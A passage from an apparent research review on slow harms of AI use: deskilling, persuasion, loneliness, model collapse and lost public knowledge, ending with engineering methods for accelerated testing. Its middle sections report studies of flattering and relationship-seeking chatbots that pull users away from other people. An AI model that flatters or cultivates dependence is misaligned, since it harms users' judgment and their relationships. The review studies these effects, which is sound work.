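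Doctors must also rely on the tool for their skill to suffer. The experienced doctors in Pedersen and colleagues' study found no more polyps with the tool (26.7%) than before they had it (28.3%), and some may have paid it little attention. Their steady performance afterward is therefore weak evidence about doctors who do rely on such a tool. An eye-tracking study that Pedersen and colleagues cite found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI to mark polyps could plausibly keep waiting when they work without it.

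The less experienced doctors did benefit from the tool, finding polyps in 39.5% of colonoscopies with it, compared with 31.9% before. In the last phase, without the tool, their rate was still 36.3%, but the three doctors with the lowest starting rates performed only 56 of the 476 colonoscopies in that phase, which raised the average. When Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as at the start (odds ratio 1.03). Patients in the last phase were also older, and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, which may have affected the rate. All seven doctors were still gaining experience over about two years, so they might have improved if they had not used the AI. However, other research suggests that trainees' detection rates level off after about 300 colonoscopies, in which case the AI would have had less learning to prevent.

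Counting only polyps of at least 5 mm focuses on those that matter more to patients, but doctors judge the size by eye, and the count would not show a loss of skill at spotting smaller polyps. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection rates did not fall after the AI was introduced. That study has a similar weakness, since doctors may improve over three years for other reasons.

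For experienced doctors, a lasting loss as large as the Polish one looks unlikely, but a smaller or temporary loss remains possible. Its effect on patients would depend on how often doctors work without the tool and how much the tool helps when they have it. Sánchez reports a randomized trial in which AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%, but Margondai and colleagues cite another that found no benefit.

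### Experiments that last minutes

Random assignment removes the problem of changing patients and hospitals, but most randomized experiments so far have involved less than an hour of AI use and a test immediately afterward.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 people online for three experiments, each with ten to fifteen minutes of problem solving. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, either alone or with a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Participants who had used AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

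Part of that gap came from how the researchers selected participants. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the practice problems, and weak participants could solve three with the assistant's help but not alone. For the second experiment, they screened people with a short test before the AI was available. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% for the AI group and 77% for the others), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% and the others 89%.

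Skipped problems are a rough measure of how much of the loss came from lack of effort. In each experiment, the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in correct answers, so skipping would explain only about half of the gap even if participants could have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest might come from missed practice, or from people entering answers without trying very hard. Participants were paid the same whether or not they were right, so they had little reason to persist.

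In the second experiment, the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the assistant. This suggests that how people use AI matters, but participants chose how to use it, so other differences between them may explain the gap.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers a programming task that required Trio, a Python library that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz shortly afterward, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Because Trio was new to all of them, the lower score reflects less learning rather than the loss of a skill they already had. The AI group finished the task only about two minutes sooner, a difference that was not statistically significant.

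The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, developers without AI ran into more errors and probably learned from fixing them. Four developers who left all the coding to the assistant averaged 39%, whereas seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups are too small for firm conclusions, but their scores fit the pattern among the hint-takers. The results also matter for technical debt, because developers who cannot find errors will have trouble repairing the code an agent leaves behind.

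In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had about 1,000 Turkish high school students practice mathematics with an unrestricted GPT-4 chatbot, with a guided tutor, or without AI. The unrestricted chatbot raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower on an exam than students who had practiced without AI. Trattner notes that the guided tutor, which was built to support learning instead of giving answers, largely avoided that loss. Because the researchers assigned the tools at random, this is better evidence than the comparisons between people who chose to ask for hints or answers.

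In a smaller experiment, people with access to AI improved at a task, but by less than people without it. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, tested 124 people on logic puzzles before, during and after a 20-minute phase in which some could buy hints from a simulated AI. Participants started at roughly two correctly placed objects per minute, a measure that combines speed and accuracy. This rose by 1.95 objects per minute in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group offered expensive hints and 1.32 in the group offered cheap ones. In the final phase, all groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-hint group took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI.

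On average, those groups did not get worse at puzzles. People with cheap hints may have learned more slowly, but the evidence is weak because the difference in gains was not statistically significant. Without the initial test, researchers could easily have mistaken their slower times at the end for deskilling.

Some gains can also outlast the assistance. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and write to their boss about it, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then answered follow-up questions without AI. The AI users did no worse than the others, and AI users with less education did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations, a small part of the 1.24 they had gained on the main task.

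The follow-up questions were about the same business problem, so they measured how well participants understood and remembered it, but not whether they could analyze a new one. Scores were substantially higher only among participants who both used the AI intensively and put sustained effort into the task. This again suggests that AI does more harm when people use it in place of their own thinking than when they use it alongside.

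None of these experiments measured a lasting loss. Liu and colleagues mention a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had studied with ChatGPT did worse on a delayed test, but they too were learning the material for the first time. The evidence for lasting benefits is no stronger. A widely read meta-analysis reported that ChatGPT improves learning, but the journal later retracted it, according to 404 Media's *'Nature' Publisher Retracts Paper on the Benefits of ChatGPT in Education*.

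### Records that last years

To study longer exposure, researchers have used records that schools and companies already kept. Nobody assigned AI use at random, so they had to find a comparison that isolates its effect.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems with graph problems, using data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot and copy back the answer within seconds, but a graph problem requires reading a plot and manipulating it on the screen. If students were using chatbots to avoid work, they should have sped up more on word problems than on graph problems.

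Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. It fell by 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, with no detectable change in fifth grade. On a college placement test from the same company, students also sped up on word problems when they worked unsupervised, but not when they were supervised. This is strong evidence that students were using AI, though the researchers could not observe it directly.

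To find out whether students also learned less, the researchers looked at supervised placement tests. About one question in 30 is assigned at random instead of by the platform's adaptive software, which gave them 6,698 answers to 66 questions. They fitted the model

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \delta_j + \tau_q + \beta\,(W_j \times T_q)$$

where *P* is the probability of a correct answer, $\delta_j$ is the easiness of question *j*, and $\tau_q$ captures whatever affected all questions in quarter *q*. $W_j$ is 1 for word problems and 0 for graph problems, and $T_q$ counts the quarters since ChatGPT's release. The coefficient β therefore measures how much word problems lost relative to graph problems in each quarter.

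The estimate was −0.026, meaning the odds of a correct answer fell by about 2.6% per quarter. Over eleven quarters, this multiplies the odds by 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.56 to 0.98. If 60% of students could solve a word problem at the start, about 53% could at the end, with an interval from about 46% to nearly 60%. The evidence therefore only just establishes a decline, and its size is very uncertain.

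Anything that gradually made word problems harder than graph problems after 2022 would appear in the model as an effect of AI. A decline in reading would do this, and students who reached college in those years had gone through school during the pandemic. Trends for the two kinds of problem did not differ significantly before ChatGPT's release, but the supervised test data begin only in mid-2020, and a modest drift could go undetected in a sample this small.

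Rismanchian and colleagues argue that no other explanation fits, because the odds of solving word problems on unsupervised tests rose by 85% over the same period. That increase suggests that students were using AI during those tests. But if their reading had declined for unrelated reasons, they would still have done worse on supervised tests and better on tests where they could use a chatbot. The researchers also could not link a student's AI use during study to that student's later test result. Four of the five researchers work for the company that owns the platform.

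The steady quarterly decline also does not show how one person's skill changes with continued use. New students took the test each quarter, so the trend could have arisen because more of them had used AI, or had used it for more of their homework. Each student might have suffered a fixed loss, even as the harm to the population grew.

In June 2025, 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one Chinese county were asked in a survey when they had first used generative AI. In *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) linked the answers to as much as 30 months of each student's school records. They then used difference-in-differences, as He and colleagues did for software projects, to compare students who had started using AI with students who never had.

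The two groups had almost identical scores before adoption. Six months after adoption, homework scores were 18% higher and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20% lower. Scores fell by a similar amount on a county-wide exam that had the same questions for every school, so the drop was not caused by teachers adjusting their own exams.

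An effect of 20% is very large, equal to 1.4 standard deviations of the students' average scores. One alternative explanation is that students started using AI when they lost interest in school. Strömberg and colleagues answer that only five students in their sample had a drop that large over six months without using AI. A sudden loss of interest is therefore unlikely to explain most of the effect, though students who were losing interest may have relied on AI most heavily. Students also reported from memory when they started using AI. Teachers told them to check when they had registered for their AI tools, but nobody verified that they did, and a student might date the start to the term when schoolwork became difficult.

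Strömberg and colleagues also report a delayed effect on the high school and college entrance exams. The average loss among all AI users who took them was about 7%. Among students who had started using AI at least two years earlier, it was 24% on the high school exam and 18% on the college exam. A six-month study would have missed most of this loss.

The harm consists of knowledge that students never acquired, and it can grow slowly even if the damage to each lesson stays the same. Students lose little at first because entrance exams cover several years of material, most of which they learned before they had AI. Suppose an exam covers three years equally and students learn everything 20% less well after they start using AI. The loss would be about 3% after six months, 7% after a year and 13% after two.

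The figures at two years are higher than 13%, which might mean that gaps in earlier knowledge made later lessons harder to follow. It might also be because those students adopted AI early. The researchers had entrance exam results after adoption only for June 2025, so every student with two years of exposure had started by mid-2023, when few others were using AI. The researchers therefore cannot separate the effect of using AI for longer from the effect of starting early. The difference could matter because the estimated loss after five months of use fell from about 25% in early 2023 to about 16% by June 2025, perhaps as students and teachers adapted.

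About 81% of AI users scored well on their homework but finished it faster than the fastest students without AI, which suggests that they were copying answers. Those who spent as long on homework as non-users lost little. This fits the experiments with guided tutors and hints. Strömberg and colleagues also cite a Harvard trial in which physics students learned more in less time with a carefully designed AI tutor. But few students in the county kept working as before. Strömberg wrote in an email, quoted in the essay *The 50 Percent Problem*, that only four students who had used AI for over five months were spending more than 65 minutes on homework.

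The students kept using AI throughout the study, so it contains no evidence on whether skills recover after people stop. A student who has missed two years of practice could presumably catch up, but nobody has measured how long that takes.

### A decade of older automation

Some older technologies, such as cockpit automation, have been in use long enough to show their effects over many years. Margondai and colleagues summarize research by Casner and colleagues (2014) in which automation left pilots' manual flying largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. A withdrawal test in which pilots only had to hold a steady course would have missed most of that loss.

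Not every tool weakens its users' skills. Margondai and colleagues cite two meta-analyses, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which calculators improved students' skills. These findings are only partly reassuring about AI, because students with a calculator still have to work out which calculation is needed, whereas a chatbot can do the whole problem.

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes deskilling through office software at an accounting firm. The staff had relied for more than a decade on a program that handled the accounting for fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using the program, the accountants found that they could no longer do the work properly themselves. Neither they nor their managers had noticed the loss while the program was running, because the accounts were still correct.

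The study relies on what people at one firm reported, and nobody had tested the accountants before the program arrived. Over a decade, some experienced staff had probably left, and newer employees may never have learned the task, so the firm could have lost more skill than any individual did. The case therefore cannot show how quickly the ability faded, but it shows how an organization can lose a skill without any sign in its results. Similarly, the radiation oncology staff described by Ehsan and colleagues felt their intuition rusting while their work got faster. The firm might have discovered the problem years earlier if it had run withdrawal tests, such as having staff prepare one set of accounts by hand each year.

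## Changes in opinions, relationships and shared information

Researchers can look for deskilling by comparing people who used AI with people who did not. This comparison works less well for detecting harmful changes in opinions, friendships and published text, because the two groups talk to each other and read the same things. These changes can spread through a whole population while the difference between users and non-users stays small.

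### Why the cause is hard to isolate

Suppose a chatbot moves its users' opinions about a tax by 4 points, and the users then move their friends' opinions by 2 points. An experiment that compares the users with those friends would show an effect of only 2 points. It would miss half of the change in the users and all of the change in the friends. If everyone in a town read the same AI-written news, comparing residents with each other would show no effect, even if the news had changed their opinions.

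People also choose how much to use AI. If someone becomes more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be isolating them, or they may be turning to it because they are isolated, or both. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give this uncertainty as one reason slow harms attract less attention than sudden ones.

The hardest cases involve feedback loops that run through a system's own training data. *Long-Term Risks in ML Systems*, an overview of such loops, gives the example of crime-prediction software. Two neighborhoods might have the same amount of crime even though, by chance, the police recorded 55 arrests in one last year and 45 in the other.

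1. A model trained on those records predicts more crime in the first neighborhood.
2. The police department responds by sending 70% of its patrols there.
3. Officers record only the crime they come across. If a patrol leads to the same number of arrests in either place, the next 100 arrests split 70 to 30.
4. The department retrains the model on the new records, and it now predicts a much larger difference.

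The new arrests appear to confirm the prediction, even though crime has not changed. Counting arrests per patrol would reveal the error, because that rate is the same in both places, but calculating it requires a record of where the patrols went. The equivalent for chatbots would be a record of what people had read or heard from an AI before they wrote the text used to train the next model. Most text on the web has no such record.

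People who have not been exposed to AI are also becoming scarce. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) cites estimates that more than a billion people use generative AI, and those who avoid it probably differ from everyone else in other ways. Few AI researchers have studied AI's cognitive and mental-health harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard ran a keyword search of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found 10 on these harms. They searched only titles and abstracts, and much of the relevant research appears in psychology and economics.

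### Opinions

For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built a chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned some participants to a version that argued against the participant's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It argued only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

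Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. On whether to support a payment of $1,500 a month, that was about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). Another group used the ordinary chatbot for eight weeks, then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. That conversation moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

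Participants answered a question about basic income every week, so the experiment tests whether effects accumulated as well as the effect at the end. The weekly differences ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 standard deviations, with no clear sign of growth. However, participants were exposed to little persuasion. After five weeks, only a third of the treated participants had been in a conversation that mentioned basic income. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the platform, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

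Participants averaged 3.0 such conversations when the chatbot argued for basic income and 1.8 when it argued against. Each conversation typically included 54 words about basic income. Over eight weeks, that comes to roughly 100 to 160 words on the subject, fewer than the 212 in one open conversation.

Other results suggest that the effect did not build up. The one-third of participants whose conversations offered the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the one-third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no further. The effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a conversation with an opening within a day of the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one within a week. A fading effect would produce this pattern, although people who discuss the economy just before a survey may differ from the rest.

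Part of the gap between covert and open persuasion comes from timing, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterward. In a separate test with the same participants, a chatbot's favorable account of social media moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations at first and by 0.101 three weeks later. If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded at the same rate, it would still be about 0.22 standard deviations after three weeks, six times the covert effect.

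The result applies to one issue and to a chatbot directed by written instructions. A company could train a model to persuade or have it raise politics more often, though users might notice. Even with this restrained version, participants rated the chatbot slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

### Loneliness and dependence

Trials of chatbots as companions have produced seemingly conflicting results, partly because they compare different things. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. None of these conditions had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

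People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes on all four measures. Lonely people may have talked to it more, so this does not show that heavier use caused those outcomes. The trial also does not test whether harm accumulates, since the researchers did not assign anyone to heavier or longer use. Every group had a chatbot, so the trial could not detect a harm common to all the versions.

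In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. Compared with the other half, the people asked to talk to AI became lonelier and more depressed, were less satisfied with their lives, and ate more dinners alone. They still enjoyed the conversations, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, who puts the sample at 12,365 people.

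A developer who asked users to rate each conversation would therefore have seen good ratings. The French result covers only the effect at the end of the month, so it cannot show whether loneliness rose steadily or jumped in the first few days. The participants were also told to have personal conversations, which many might never have had otherwise.

Some comparisons don't show harm. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week randomized study of 296 first-year students in which only texting with another student reduced loneliness. A supportive chatbot did no more than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Li and colleagues cite research in which AI companions reduced loneliness for a short time after use, and Osmonbekov mentions a New York program in which nearly 1,000 older adults reported less loneliness. Whether a chatbot helps or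 harms someone may depend on whether they would otherwise have talked to nobody or spent time with a friend.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing whether the effect grows. They used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity, to make five versions of one chatbot whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version every weekday for four weeks, and about 1,500 others had a single conversation.

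At first, people found the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Over the same month, their sadness at ending conversations rose by about 2 points a week, somewhat faster with the warm versions. Most of that rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, so it may have been a reaction to the end of the study rather than a growing attachment to something they enjoyed less.

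People who had used the warm versions for a month were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future, by 5.8 points, while one conversation had no significant effect. The effect may have built up over the month, but Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the long or the short trial. People in the short trial also answered a month after their only conversation, while those in the long trial answered just after a month of daily conversations. Their answers may therefore have differed because of how recently they had talked to the chatbot, rather than how much.

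The warm versions had no detectable effect on emotional health, with an interval of 0.05 standard deviations in either direction. This is compatible with the French result because Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones. If talking to any chatbot displaces time with other people, both groups would have lost that time.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Compared with participants who used a neutral AI, those who discussed personal problems with a flattering one became more inclined to seek its advice relative to that of friends and family. This shift appeared early and persisted, but did not build up. Users of the flattering AI were also slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70 on a 7-point scale),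 although they spent as much time with others as before.

One measure, how understood participants felt by the AI, did grow over the weeks. In the British trial, it declined in every group. The two trials used different models and questions, and either difference could explain the conflicting results. How often people talked to the chatbot may also matter, since they did so every weekday in the British trial and every other day in the flattery study. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a shorter trial with 992 people, found that over five days closeness to the AI depended more on repeated contact than on whether the model knew anything about the user.

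Some of these changes could affect how models are trained. Using a warm chatbot makes people more likely to want another. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which sharing emotions with an AI made people more likely to choose an AI over a human when asked immediately afterward. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three styles of chatbot, 55% preferred the flattering one. Developers train on preferences like these, as OpenAI did before its GPT-4o update. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior rose by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. Each step has some support, but the rise across models could also come from deliberate design, and no experiment has tested the whole cycle.

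### Evidence from a year of use, and from stopping

Observational studies cover longer periods than these trials. For *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Those who kept using it for companionship had lower well-being, mainly because they saw other people less. But only 439 users answered the second survey, and people who had done well without the service may have been less likely to reply.

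*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults for 12 months and found signs that social chatbot use and loneliness influence each other. Increased use of social chatbots predicted greater loneliness on a single question about isolation, but not on a broader measure of social connection. People who felt less connected on the broader measure later used chatbots more. If both effects are real, they could reinforce each other, though the researchers call their analysis exploratory.

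Researchers who take AI away from existing users don't need to find people who have never used it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Most had used them mainly for work and practical tasks. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and spent time with more people. Some participants described asking relatives or colleagues for things they would normally have asked ChatGPT for, such as recipes.

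Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. It may have lasted because the two-week group was using AI less than before, as its members reported, or because they had renewed some contacts. However, ChatGPT usage data, which about half of the participants shared, showed no significant difference in use between the groups.

Two findings hint that the effects build up over time. The gap in daily social contact widened over the two weeks, and loneliness fell more among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. But the researchers did not assign the length of past use, and early adopters may differ from later ones. The experiment mainly measures the effect of a two-week break and cannot show how loneliness developed over the preceding years.

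Dropout was also higher in the one-day group, where 74% completed the final survey, compared with about 86% of the two-week group. Participants knew which group they were in and had agreed to give up AI for payment, so some may have reported the improvement they expected. There was no significant effect on mood or general well-being.

### Models that train on model output

AI systems also change the text that people and later models learn from. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues described an extreme case in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. Quality fell with each generation, a decline they called *model collapse*. Given the start of a passage about medieval architecture, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits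 with different-colored tails.

Rare material disappears first. If a phrase occurs in one of every 1,000 documents, a sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of missing it, and a model trained only on that sample cannot pass it on. The range of common material shrinks too. Suppose each model estimates how widely some quantity varies from *M* examples and then generates *M* examples for its successor. If the model uses the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, its estimate is slightly too small on average, and the expected variance after *n* generations is

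$$V_n = V_0\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right)^n$$

After 100 generations, 37% of the original variance is left with 100 examples per generation, and 99% is left with 10,000. The loss is a clear example of an accumulating harm because each generation looks almost the same as the last.

These results depend on throwing away the old data each time. In Shumailov's own experiments, keeping 10% of the original text greatly reduced the damage. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues went further in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, also from 2024, and let each generation train on all the earlier data, human and generated. For a simple statistical model (linear regression), they worked out how the error grows. If *e* is the error of a model trained once on real data, then after *n* generations

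$$\text{Error with replacement} = n\,e$$

$$\text{Error with accumulation} = e\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\,e$$

After ten generations, the error is ten times the original in the first case and about 1.55 times in the second. In the second case, each new batch adds mistakes but makes up a shrinking share of the whole. The researchers found the same contrast in experiments with small language models and image models.

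All of this comes from simulations and mathematics. In practice, developers keep old human text, filter what they collect and test the results. Leading models kept improving from 2024 to 2026 while generated text spread across the web. The remaining concern is the supply of new human knowledge. An archive from 2022 preserves the facts and variety of older human text, but it doesn't contain the fix for a bug in software released in 2026.

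### Variety and public knowledge in the field

Several groups have measured changes in the supply of human text. In the 2024 paper *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs examined Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity there fell by about 25% relative to similar sites in Russia and China, where access to ChatGPT was restricted, and to mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time.

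In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, from the same year, Burtch, Lee and Chen also found a decline at Stack Overflow, but none in comparable groups on Reddit. They suggest that social ties among members protected those groups. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that the site's human page views had fallen by about 8% in a year. It attributed the drop partly to AI answers in search engines. Fewer readers could eventually mean fewer volunteer editors, but page views do not measure contributions.

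A fall in questions may do little harm if chatbots take over the easy ones that people had already answered many times on the site. The loss matters more if people also stop publishing solutions to new problems, because then neither other people nor later models can learn from them. These figures show that people moved away from a public source, but not that AI models have become worse as a result.

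The evidence on variety is similar. *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment with about 300 writers in which stories written with AI-generated ideas scored higher but resembled each other more. The experiment measured the effect after one session, without any feedback from one round of writing to the next.

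In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analyzed 41 million scientific papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but AI-assisted research covered about a 4.6% narrower range of topics. The records go back to 1980, so much of the AI is older machine learning, which works best where data are plentiful. Scientists may therefore have moved toward subjects with good data, which is a different process from chatbots making everyone's prose alike. The comparison is also observational, and ambitious scientists in crowded fields may have been the first to adopt AI, which could partly explain the differences.

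### The comparison with social media

Social media is the closest precedent for a technology whose effects on opinion and relationships might take years to appear. Li and colleagues point out that a feed can consist entirely of acceptable posts and still show someone a narrow range of views for years. In one study they cite, people became more likely to express moral outrage after their earlier posts expressing it received approval. This also changed what others read.

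Social media use may not affect everyone in the same way. In one study of adolescents, the link between social media use and momentary well-being was positive for some, negative for others and close to zero for the rest. An average across users could therefore hide a serious harm to a minority. Another study found that showing people opposing political views can increase polarization, so adding those views to a narrow feed may deepen the divisions it was meant to reduce.

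Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media has done. Experiments support a small average effect. In *The effect of deactivating Facebook and Instagram on users' emotional state*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues paid tens of thousands of people to leave Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election. Six weeks without Facebook improved emotional state by about 0.06 standard deviations, and six weeks without Instagram by about 0.04. But such an experiment removes one person from a network that everyone else still uses. Someone who leaves alone may miss out on friends' plans, but if a whole school left, the friends might make plans another way. A technology's effect on society could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect of one person's break from it.

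Facebook allowed a better comparison because it opened at different American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared colleges that already had Facebook with colleges that did not yet, and found that its arrival worsened students' mental health. This comparison captures the effects students have on one another, which deactivating individual accounts cannot. ChatGPT became available in most countries at once, so there is no similar staggered release across colleges or towns to study. A developer could create one by releasing a feature to randomly chosen regions at different times.

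Chatbots also differ from feeds in ways that could make slow harm either more or less likely. A feed mostly selects from what other people have posted, while a chatbot writes a new reply to each objection and may remember earlier conversations. Li and colleagues hypothesize that this tightens the feedback between a system and its user, but they do not compare the size of the effects. Chatbot conversations are also harder for outsiders to inspect than public posts, because usually only the user and the company can see them. On the other hand, most people use general-purpose assistants for practical tasks and seldom discuss politics with them, which is the main reason the covert persuasion experiment had so few political conversations to work with.

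## How accelerated testing works on machines

Engineers have long had to predict slow damage from short tests. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a communications satellite, whose builders may have only eight months to test components that must work for 10 or 15 years. An *accelerated test* runs a product more heavily or in harsher conditions, so that failures that would normally take years appear sooner. Its *acceleration factor* is the number of hours of normal use that one hour of testing represents. If the factor is 100, a little over five weeks of testing represents ten years. The factor is difficult to determine. *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Hong, Lian and colleagues, 2021) discusses adapting reliability methods to AI, but engineers developed accelerated tests for physical products.

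### Three ways to shorten a test

The simplest way to accelerate a test is to run the product more often. One washing machine bearing has a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. If engineers run the machine 16 times a day, or 112 loads a week, the acceleration factor is 112/8 = 14, and half the bearings should fail within about ten months. The earliest failures provide useful information, so a few weeks of testing may be enough.

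This calculation assumes that the bearing lasts for the same number of loads, about 5,000, however quickly they follow one another. A toaster with no time to cool between uses gets hotter than it would in a kitchen, and may fail after fewer uses. Some copier parts, however, last for more copies when the machine prints faster. Running a machine more often also doesn't speed up damage that occurs while it stands idle, so if the bearing rusts, a ten-month test produces only ten months of rust.

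Engineers can instead raise a stress such as heat or voltage, which also works for products that already run all day. Escobar and Meeker describe a test of generator insulation meant for use at 120 volts per millimeter of thickness. Engineers tested 15 samples at each of five levels, from 170 to 220 volts per millimeter, for about nine months. All 15 samples failed at the highest level and none at the lowest, so the test gave the least information about the conditions closest to normal use. Across the five levels, the insulation's life appeared to fall with roughly the ninth power of the voltage. One hour at 170 volts per millimeter would then represent about 23 hours of normal use, because (170/120)⁹ is about 23. It would represent about 11 hours if the exponent were 7, and about 46 if it were 11.

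Another option is *degradation testing*, in which engineers measure wear before anything fails. In a test of light-emitting diodes (LEDs), engineers counted an LED as failed once it had lost 40% of its light. None had lost that much when the test ended, but the loss grew in proportion to the square root of time, so the engineers could estimate when each LED would fail. On that pattern, an LED that lost 10% of its light in 1,000 hours would lose 40% in 16,000 hours. If the loss were instead proportional to time, it would reach 40% after 4,000 hours, so the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the curve.

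### Tests that only look for weak points

Some tests use conditions so extreme that engineers cannot use the results to estimate how long a product will last. In a *highly accelerated limit test* (HALT), they increase stresses such as heat and vibration until the product breaks. They then look for the cause, decide whether the same failure could happen in normal use, and strengthen the design if it could.

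HALT measures how much stress a design can withstand, not how long it will last, so a product that survives ten minutes of violent shaking may still wear out in two years. People often take the L to stand for "life", but the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Product Accelerated Testing* (2023), which reproduces an international standard, calls that name a mistake for this reason.

A failure in such a test can also be a false alarm. Escobar and Meeker mention a company that made a costly effort to remove a fault that appeared only under high stress and would never have occurred in normal use.

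### The Arrhenius calculation

Heat is one of the most common stresses in accelerated tests because it speeds up many of the chemical reactions that damage materials. In the late 1800s, the chemist Svante Arrhenius described how the speed of a reaction depends on temperature. His relationship gives the acceleration factor

$$AF = \exp\left[\frac{E}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right]$$

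where exp means the number *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. *E* is the *activation energy*, the energy barrier that molecules must overcome to react, measured in electronvolts (eV). The higher it is, the more strongly heat speeds up the reaction. The constant *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ eV per kelvin. $T_{\text{use}}$ and $T_{\text{test}}$ are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, in kelvins, which are degrees Celsius plus 273.15.

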